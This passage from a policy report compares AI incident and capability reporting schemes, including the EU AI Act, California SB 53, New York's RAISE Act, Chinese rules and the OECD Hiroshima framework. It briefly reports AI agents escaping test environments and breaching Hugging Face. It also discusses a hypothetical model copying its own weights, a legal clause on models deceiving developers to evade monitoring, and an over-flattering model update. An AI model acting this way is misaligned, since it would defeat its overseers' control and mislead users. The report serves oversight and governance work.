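These figures are rough. Each model attempted 156 tasks per language, once, so chance alone could shift a result by about eight percentage points either way. Some failures also came from agents' inability to use their tools rather than from a lack of caution. Seah and colleagues say their main purpose was to learn how to run such tests. They found that the judging models disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judging models classed the request as harmless. Someone reviewing a capability report could not catch such a mistake from the automatic scores alone, without seeing the agent's actions.

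In these exercises, unlike in peer review, no government submits a report on itself. Seah and colleagues also do not name the models, so no company or ministry has to answer for the results. This makes it easy to take part but puts little pressure on anyone to improve. The companies that report to the OECD under its Hiroshima framework describe their own practices, but the institutes do not review those reports together.

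The work is also unevenly divided. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no documented record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where the first two are spoken, is not a member. A government that only grades results produced elsewhere can contribute knowledge, but it cannot repeat a test if it doubts the outcome.

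The network's more lasting contribution may be a common testing method. In July 2026 it completed its first best practice document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, keep results comparable and record what happened. Canada's institute separately advised evaluators to publish their purpose and methods but withhold material that could help attackers. If members test the same way, they can check each other's findings, much as nuclear regulators can question one another because their countries run similar plants.

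China is not a member and did not take part in any of the exercises, although the institutes tested models in Mandarin. It does not refuse review in general, since it sent experts to France and Morocco and belongs to the nuclear convention. But Beijing is unlikely to see the network as neutral. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The United States was also absent from the third and most recent exercise, so neither of the two countries that lead in frontier AI took part.

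## What an AI incident or capability report would contain

Governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Their definitions matter because a company has no duty to report an event that falls outside them.

### Which events count

The OECD's definitions are not binding, but other bodies often use them. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

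The EU's AI Act requires reports only of a "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that near misses do not qualify. Article 73 of the Act gives a provider two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

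Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, normally to national authorities. It has applied since 2 August 2026. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its other requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some, August 2028, so the duty probably has little effect yet. The European Commission published a draft reporting form for providers before the duty applied (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

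Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models against theft (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out the details. It repeats the deadlines of two, ten and 15 days and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Companies that have not signed the Code must show in some other way that they meet the duty.

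California's law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

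Only the last can happen without harming anyone. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The duty covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the fines, of up to $1 million, apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

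New York adopted California's definition but not its 15-day deadline. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

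China regulates AI incidents through rules on content and on network security. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities, even if the content has hurt no one. Since November 2025, separate rules have required companies that run networks to report security incidents above the lowest of four grades. Most have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace administration, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Damage to data or to a business can be enough to require a report, for instance if the direct loss reaches 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

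### A stolen model

Suppose a large Californian company discovers in March 2027 that someone has stolen a copy of its newest model's weights. Nobody has been harmed, and the company does not know who did it. The company sells the model in New York and the EU and has signed the EU's Code. For comparison, suppose a Chinese company suffers the same theft.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Events without harm | The stolen weights |
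|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Nobody has to report | None | Included, as hazards | A hazard, and possibly an incident |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Excluded | No report, as the model is not itself a high-risk system |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Developers to the Commission's AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Security breaches included by the Code | Report within 5 days |
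| California | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only deception by a model | No report |
| New York | Developers to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, plus 24 hours to the police or a safety agency if life is in imminent danger | Only deception by a model | No report |
| China | Network operators to the cyberspace administration | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Damage to data and illegal content included | Probably, depending on the loss |

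The Commission would hear of the theft within five days, but the company's home state might never hear of it. California's 24-hour rule would not help, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Even if the company feared that the thief was about to launch an attack with the model, it might have no duty to report under California's law.

An earlier text from the New York State Senate had a wider rule, which counted the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this with California's wording. California's Senate Bill 53 has a second, broader definition in its section on whistleblowers that includes thefts causing loss of property, but that definition helps decide which employees the law protects and does not create a duty to report.

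Because the thief is unknown, the company might be unable in the first days to rule out that the model had copied its own weights. If investigators later found that the model had deceived the company to do so, the deception clause could apply, and the 15 days would begin only then.

Two officials could also disagree in good faith about the OECD's terms. Perset and Aranda count financial losses and violations of industrial property as harm to property, which suggests the theft was an incident. But the harm must also result from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and here a thief caused it. Under the Chinese rules, officials would have to decide how much a company has directly lost when it still has its own copy.

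These gaps limit what governments can share with each other, since a government cannot pass on a notification it never receives. It could instead ask companies to report such events voluntarily.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sets out companies' reasons for resisting a broader legal duty in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The paper distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it while the incident is under way.

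The Forum wants companies to share most near misses and false alarms voluntarily. It argues that a broad reporting duty would make serious cases harder to spot, and that companies would share less if anything they shared could trigger a legally required report. Its six members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements in security but gives no examples.

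The Forum's preference is not surprising, since its members would bear the burden of a wider reporting duty. Others want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, partly because small harms can add up, as Sidhu and colleagues note. There are options between these positions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The Forum's worry about volume hardly applies to stolen weights, because thefts of frontier models should be rare and a company can recognise one without much debate over definitions.

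A notice from one government to another does not fit neatly into any of the Forum's three categories. An event triggers it, as with incident reporting, but the sender acts voluntarily and expects similar notices in return, as with sharing. The receiving government may also have to respond quickly, so it needs to know at once whether to act.

### The OECD's 29 fields

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 fields for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. The selection began with 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. The framework keeps the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and adds 19 others.

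| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Incident details | Title\*; description\*; how the AI system relates to the incident\*; who is submitting the report\*; date of first known occurrence; countries; supporting material\*; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm | Severity\*; type of harm\*; amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
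| People and planet | Groups affected; effects on human rights; OECD principles concerned |
| Economic context | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | Link to the training data |
| Model | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | The system's task; its highest level of autonomy |
| Other | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

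The mandatory fields suit a form that anyone can fill in, including a victim who does not know which company built the system, but they are a poor fit for governments. A valid report can omit the date, the country, the system and its developer. The form also requires supporting material, which is easy to provide for someone who has read a news article but awkward for a company reporting a theft that is still secret.

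The lowest severity level on the form is "hazard", so the form accepts near misses. The optional field for steps to reproduce the incident is risky if the fault is a broken safeguard. Perset and colleagues expect other bodies to adapt the form, for instance by making more fields mandatory.

California's incident form is much shorter. It covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, New York's will have the same four fields.

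### A form for incomplete information

Sidhu and colleagues designed their template for reporters who do not yet know everything about an incident. A receiving body gives each incident a number that links the first report to later updates and a final version. Reporters can mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown.

Unlike the OECD's form, the template requires the model's name and version, and the dates on which the incident began, was discovered and ended. The reporter must also give a name, affiliation and role, the model's intended use, the people or things affected, the type of harm and the suspected causes. Details such as the system's autonomy, architecture, tools and safeguards are optional, as are the number of people affected and the economic damage.

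The stolen model also fits this template badly. The template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal, but the company's own copy never stopped working and the thief can keep the other indefinitely. The checkboxes for intended use include medical diagnosis, recruitment and content generation, and most of them could apply to a general-purpose model.

Requiring suspected causes in a first report is also ambitious, even with "unknown" as an option. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made a model excessively flattering. OpenAI was unsure why, and suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem together. The Commission's template leaves definitive causes to the final report, which seems more realistic. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns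 against deadlines that assume a company has finished its analysis.

Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should include from what companies should keep and show to investigators on request, such as an agent's activity logs. This saves work and keeps sensitive records out of reports, but it only works if the records still exist when investigators ask for them. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this period may end before anyone notices a slow attack.

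Readers also need to know roughly how many people use a system. If a chatbot causes 100 incidents in a year when it has 1 million users, and 200 the next year when it has 4 million, the count has doubled but the rate per user has halved. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that a raw count can also reflect media attention and late reporting. In their study of 75 incidents with self-driving cars, taken from a database built on press reports, the average reporting delay was 170 days. A recent year may therefore have few reports only because some incidents have not been reported yet.

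### What a capability report can borrow from California

California already requires much of what a capability report would need. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

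Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They file it confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A reporting scheme tied to releases would miss this internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, discovered the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026 while testing unreleased models.

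### Why test scores make poor reports

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, measures progress only while models still fail many of the tasks. Suppose a model passes 20% of them, odds of one to four, and progress doubles those odds every two months. Later models will pass 67% after six months, 94% after a year and 99% after eighteen months. By then, a strong model and a much stronger one will get nearly the same score. This pace is invented, but real scores have followed a similar pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered 39% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when researchers published it in November 2023. Ten months later, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 78% of the hardest questions, more than human experts had. Test questions also spread online, where developers may collect them as training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers.

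Scores from different developers are hard to compare even when the tests are new. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a developer that allows ten attempts will report a much higher score than one that allows a single attempt. Scores also depend on which tools the model can use and whether it refuses dangerous requests during the test, in which case the score partly measures its safeguards.

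Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose them. Two companies can therefore each report that its model is below its threshold for biological weapons and mean different things.

### Why a yearly return is too slow

If AI reports followed the calendar of the Biological Weapons Convention, a model released in January would first appear in a return fifteen months later, as an outbreak does. If companies spread their releases evenly over the year, the average delay would be about nine and a half months. In that time, a company that released a new model every three months would have replaced the model three times. Other governments would get an accurate record of past models, but could not learn from it what they currently faced.

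A better schedule would require a report when a developer releases a model or finds that one has crossed a threshold, plus a short nil report every three months confirming that nothing else has changed. The extra work for large developers should be small because California already expects them to summarise any internal assessments every three months.

### A capability report without test content

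The report would leave out the test questions, the model's answers and detailed scores. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example | Cost to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | General-purpose model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in internal use only | Little work, but confirms that an unreleased model exists |
| Domains tested | Biology, cyber attacks and automated AI research; chemistry not tested | Little work, but shows where testing is missing |
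| Threshold reached | Biology: helps an expert. Cyber attacks: helps a novice | The most sensitive field, since it tells rivals what is possible and may attract regulators |
| Safeguards | Filters active; outside testers found one bypass, which the developer has fixed | Needs a security review, so that the entry does not guide attackers |
| Dates | Tests finished 12 February; model last changed 3 March | Almost no work, but can show that the tests are out of date |

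The threshold field needs a scale that every developer shares. It could have four steps for each domain: no real help beyond public sources, help for a novice, help for an expert, and better than the experts. California's definition of catastrophic risk already refers to "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A rating on this scale would keep its meaning after the benchmark behind it had gone out of date. It would still depend on the developer's judgement, so a government would have to ask what evidence supports it or have its own institute repeat the tests.

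The two dates matter because developers keep changing models after testing them. In the example, the developer changed the model nineteen days after the tests ended, so a reader would know to ask whether the results still held.

### The smallest useful incident notice

The first notice of an incident should contain only what another government needs to decide whether to act. Most of its fields come from the forms already described. The main addition is a line on protective steps the reader should take, which none of those forms has a field for.

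| Field | Reason to include it | Cost to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Number, and whether this is a first notice, an update or a final report | Links incomplete reports | A minute |
| Sender and a contact who can answer questions | Lets the reader check the notice | Someone must be on duty |
| Dates of the event and its discovery, marked known, estimated or unknown | The OECD's form makes the date optional | Little work, but shows how long the company failed to notice |
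| Model class | Tells the reader how serious the event could be | May reveal an unreleased model |
| Type of event, from a short list that includes stolen weights, loss of control, deception by a model and failed safeguards | Covers events without harm | Lawyers will want to check the choice |
| Harm so far: none known, suspected or confirmed | Separates a near miss from an emergency | Possible admission of liability, often before the facts are clear |
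| Whether the event is continuing | Shows how urgent it is | Requires a quick judgement that may prove wrong |
| Protective steps for the reader | Makes the notice useful | Expert time, and a risk of revealing the weakness |

Suspected causes, the scale of use and the amount of harm can go in a later report. Logs and steps to reproduce the event should stay with the company, which would promise to keep them for investigators.

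For the stolen model, the notice would state that someone had copied the weights of a frontier model, give an estimated date, and record that the company knew of no harm and had not recovered the copy. The protective steps might be to watch for a particular kind of cyber attack. An engineer who knew the facts could write this in under an hour, though legal review would probably take longer.

Most of the burden of reporting therefore comes from exposure rather than paperwork, and a shorter form does little to reduce it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals from 2027. To get companies to report stolen weights voluntarily, a government would probably have to offer at least that much confidentiality and promise not to use a prompt notice as evidence against the company that sent it.

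## AI reporting schemes already running

Many AI companies already publish voluntary reports on how they manage risk. The questions about the arms control regimes also apply here: how many members report, whether they report again the next year, how much they disclose, and who can read the reports. The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the closest comparison because governments asked for it, an international body runs it, and companies have had two rounds in which to report.

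### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That October its leaders agreed on a code of conduct listing 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and marking AI-generated content. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies applied the code. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, records that 20 organisations in ten countries tested a draft reporting form that summer. The OECD opened the reporting scheme on 7 February 2025.

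The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, documents them, manages incidents, marks AI-generated content, invests in safety research and serves wider social goals. Organisations answered in their own words, with no page limit. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the first 24 reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. The questions are about practices, so a company can explain how it handles incidents without describing one. In arms control terms, the report is a yearly declaration, not an incident or capability report.

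Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD then publishes each report in full, which makes the scheme much more open than the biological regime. But because the reports are public, organisations must leave out anything confidential, so the reports contain only what a company is willing to let its competitors read.

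An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related group of governments), or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot report. The OECD list of reports at the end of November 2026 included none from China. A Chinese company's European subsidiary might qualify, but the report would then come from the subsidiary and not from the people who train the models.

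### Participation after two rounds

In April 2025 the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and 15 others. Six more organisations reported by the end of the year. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026. By then 66 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process, but governments can join without persuading any company to report.

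On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in Paris and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. Between June and September, 31 did so. Four more reports followed in November, making 35.

| | 2025 round | 2026 round, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that reported | 25 | 35 |
| Of these, based in Japan | 9 | 8 |
| Based in the United States | 7 | 7 |
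| Based in France | 0 | 10 |
| Signatories of the Seoul safety commitments | 5 | 5 |

Under the pilot rules, organisations must submit a new report at least every 12 months, and those that miss the deadline can lose their place on the public list of participants. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations (64%) have reported again. The other nine are all past the 12-month limit. They include Amazon, SoftBank, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, Japan's Preferred Networks, and TELUS Digital, whose Canadian parent company did renew.

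Most of the organisations that did renew were late as well. Of the 16, only Hitachi and Infosys submitted a second report within a year of the first. The most likely reason is that the OECD was replacing the form. A pilot of version 2.0 was open by March 2026, and few companies would have wanted to fill in the old version weeks before the new one arrived. Revising a form can therefore interrupt the routine it is meant to make easier, as officials working on the biological returns had warned.

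The renewal rate looks respectable beside the arms control regimes, but it covers only companies that had already volunteered once. The pledges are a harder test. The OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had promised a report, and a little over a third of them had submitted one by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. More may still do so, since the OECD first asked for reports by 1 September but now says it will include those submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

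Without the ten French organisations, the 2026 total would be 25, the same as in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and launched the new form in Paris. Japan, which started the process, had the largest national group in the first round. Companies seem to report when their own government is promoting the scheme. If the model of the reporting loop is right, a gain from a one-off campaign fades unless reporting also becomes easier or more useful. The presidency passes to the United States in 2027, and if the French firms report again that year, the simpler form is probably part of the reason.

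### Small firms and frontier models

The OECD redesigned the form largely to attract smaller companies. Bogen and colleagues classed 18 of the first 24 reporting organisations as large, with 250 or more employees. The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers and separates model developers from companies that build applications or use other people's systems, so each can focus on the questions that apply to it.

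This addressed a weakness of the first round, whose reports were informative individually but hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users.

The tick-boxes now make it possible to count some answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that had reported by September build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 had specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can reach, as well as the model. These findings are more precise than those of the OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), which covered 20 reports. The press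 release for that study, reposted by EACCNY as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, led with the finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk.

But the new figures give each organisation equal weight. The 2026 reporters include the Paris metro operator RATP, the legal research company Jus Mundi, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has reported in both years. The figure "eight of 26" doesn't show whether the companies with the most capable models are among the eight. Readers have to check the individual reports to find out.

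Total participation rose by 40% between the 2025 and 2026 rounds, but participation by frontier developers, the companies that most concern other governments, did not grow. The 20 companies that signed safety commitments after a 2024 summit in Seoul make a rough list of these developers. Five of them reported in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five reported in 2026, with the Canadian developer Cohere in place of Amazon. Meta and xAI have never reported.

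There are still good reasons to widen the scheme. Companies that use AI often see failures that its developers do not, and a small firm may learn more from filling in the form than a large one with a safety department. Widening does harm only if the OECD and the G7 judge success by the total number of participants, because the easiest way to raise that number is to recruit more small firms. Since the form already separates model developers from everyone else, the OECD could publish a participation rate and findings for developers alone.

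### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

The Seoul commitments involve less paperwork but are harder to keep. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, explains how the company will keep risks below them, and commits it not to develop or release a model if it cannot do so. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three of the 20 signatories are Chinese: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

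METR's list of published frameworks included twelve companies in late 2025. All twelve were signatories, so 60% of signatories had published a framework, and none of the twelve was Chinese. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each revised theirs at least once by then. The commitments have no secretariat to collect the documents or chase missing ones, so 60% is a fairly good result for a promise that depended on publicity alone. The rate is becoming less useful as a measure of willingness, however, because since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a framework and review it every year.

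The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China organised Chinese companies to sign an AI safety commitment, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). The first 17, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. They promised in general terms to test their models for risks and to be more open about their safety measures, whereas the Seoul text set a deadline for a particular document.

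Chinese companies do publish on safety. Qiao and colleagues cite papers from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent on subjects such as the security of computing infrastructure and model-hosting platforms. But each company chose its own subject and format, so these papers are no easier to compare than the first Hiroshima reports, and a foreign government would not expect to find a company's threshold for biological weapons in a paper on infrastructure. Three Chinese companies signed a pledge sponsored by foreign governments, which suggests that Chinese developers are not opposed to joint promises as such. Their absence from METR's list, however, is a reason to doubt that signing a pledge is enough to get companies to report.

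### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Hiroshima scheme depends on companies volunteering to report, but Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest developers with or without their consent. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

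Both the rise and the fall in the average score need some caution. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit information for scoring, and many disclosed facts they had never published, so some of the rise came from the request itself. For 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes the two averages hard to compare. But several companies that appeared in both years, including Meta and Mistral, scored much lower in 2025, which a change in the sample cannot explain.

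IBM had by far the highest score in 2025, at 95, but it has never sent a Hiroshima report. A company's participation in the OECD scheme is therefore a poor guide to how much it discloses. Outside scoring also exposes companies that disclose nothing, unlike a list of volunteers. When researchers presented a draft scoring system for the Hiroshima reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that were best at presenting themselves. The concern about self-presentation seems reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers. The concern about participation is harder to judge, but it resembles the wariness of governments that accept biological declarations but resist any assessment of them.

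### How 24 countries rate on incident reporting

Companies also need an authority that will receive their incident reports. Qiao and colleagues used public documents to rate 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Egypt, on 22 indicators of how well prepared they are to govern frontier AI. One indicator, which has five tiers, covers the reporting of incidents and near misses.

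| Tier | What the researchers had to find |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for passing the information on, and a published record of handling a particular incident since 2024; also either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and a published record |
| B | A channel, a duty or arrangements for passing information on; or both a published record and an official response |
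| C | A published record or an official response |
| D | None of these |

Only about a quarter of the countries, roughly six, reached tier S or A. By comparison, about two-thirds reached those tiers for monitoring risks, and more than 40% did so for disclosure rules and practices. Fewer than 30% did so for sharing warnings and cases with other countries and holding joint exercises, the capacity an international incident regime would depend on most.

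The result depends heavily on the published record. A country with a reporting portal and a law that companies obey, but no public trace of any case, gets the same B as a country whose portal has received nothing. The criteria favour regimes that publish reports over those that keep them confidential, even though confidentiality may be what persuades companies to report. The researchers counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, but the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems had applied for less than a month when they stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026. They also left out general cybersecurity rules, so China's four-hour deadline for reporting network incidents would probably not count.

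The study comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Its leaders come from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and the University of Cambridge. It does not combine the tiers into an overall score or ranking, and it warns that a country may have an arrangement even if the study found no evidence of it. The criteria are public, so anyone who suspects bias can reapply them. The low overall rating is in any case plausible, because many countries have only begun to write such rules.

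### What a company gets for reporting

The clearest reward for reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a public listing. The OECD displays participating organisations' names, logos and reports under what it calls the HAIP Brand, but states that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

Companies have other reasons to report. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations and found that these organisations wrote for different readers: international bodies, regulators, business customers, the public and their own staff. Some wanted to influence regulation or show that they were ready for it. Many said that preparing the report, which meant bringing departments together and agreeing on terms, was as valuable as publishing it. Diplomats gave the same reason for compiling biological returns. The benefit of preparing a report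 does not depend on who else reports, so in the model of the reporting loop it would keep some companies in the scheme even if most others left.

Business customers probably provide the strongest commercial reason to report. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's head of ethics, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that differing national definitions of risk and transparency make compliance difficult for companies, and that they need a common framework. A firm that sells software to other firms may hope to answer many customers with one document. A developer whose users are mostly the public has less to gain, which may partly explain why Meta and xAI have not taken part.

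Reporting brings little relief from regulation. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Its *Bridging frameworks* examines how the new form overlaps with and differs from the EU's rules, so a company might be able to reuse some of its work. The EU's Code of Practice offers more, since signing it helps a developer meet a legal duty, but Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Governments could also favour reporting companies when they buy AI. Qiao and colleagues recommend using safety commitments and verification records in public procurement, but a proposal gives companies less incentive than a contract they could actually lose.

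Fiercer competition is likely to reduce the detail in companies' reports before it reduces the number of companies reporting. A company is listed for filing a complete report, and extra detail earns it nothing more. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues gives ABEJA's first report as 10 pages, Hitachi's as 18 and Amazon's as 23, and all three earned the same listing. Suppose a listing is worth 3 to a company, a brief report costs 1 and a candid one costs 2. The company gains 2 from the brief report and 1 from the candid one. If competitors then become able to exploit the details, raising the cost of a candid report to 4, the company loses 1 by filing it but still gains 2 from a brief one. It would therefore keep reporting, but with less detail. The Register's reports similarly lost detail while their number was recovering.

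The evidence so far suggests this but does not prove it. The fall in Stanford's average is consistent with it, and so is Anthropic's decision to remove from METR's assessment anything that might speed up other developers. OpenAI's Seoul framework contains a more explicit sign. In April 2025 the company revised it to allow relaxing some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI first confirmed the risk had changed, said so publicly and kept its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Reciprocity would then weaken safeguards, since one company's lapse would give the others permission to relax theirs. Because OpenAI must announce the change, it would at least be visible.

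Sixteen organisations have now submitted reports in both Hiroshima rounds, so a researcher could directly check whether each one disclosed more or less the second time. The form changed between rounds, which would complicate the comparison, but a company that named its outside testers in 2025 and left them out in 2026 would be easy to spot.

### What company reports can do for trust between states

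A government that reads the Hiroshima reports can learn how a foreign company says it tests its models, who inside the company can stop a release and what it does after an incident. Officials then don't have to spend their first meetings asking about these things, and they can compare the reports with the company's later conduct. California forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which gives foreign readers some reason to believe what those companies publish.

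However, the reports are a weak basis for trust between the United States and China. Chinese officials can read Anthropic's and Google's reports, but American officials have no equivalent from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Because the reports are public, as with the UN Register, the scheme gives China no incentive to provide its own. The US government also does not vouch for its companies' answers. A mistake in a company's report therefore need not look like bad faith by Washington, but the reports cannot reassure a rival about what the US government will do. They also cover only commercial practices, so they reveal nothing about military use.

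The reports also contain little information about events. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how AI agents have recently escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The public learned of these incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the attacked companies and the developers' own announcements. OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, while officials in California said it fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. A yearly report on practices would have come too late to warn another government.

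Qiao and colleagues suggest checking companies' promises at three levels: reviewing their commitments and records, testing how their models behave, and using technical methods such as hardware that can confirm what software it is running. The Hiroshima scheme supplies material for the first level but leaves readers to review it. Adding the other two would be much harder than opening the scheme to more countries, because it would require testers that both sides accept.

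Admitting Chinese companies would be a smaller step. The OECD could accept reports from any country, though the Chinese government might not want its companies to answer to an organisation it does not belong to. Alternatively, each country could collect reports from its own companies in a common format. The Beijing-led study already recommends drawing on the OECD's common framework for incident reports, so Chinese and Western experts may find it easier to agree on what a report should contain than on who should receive it.

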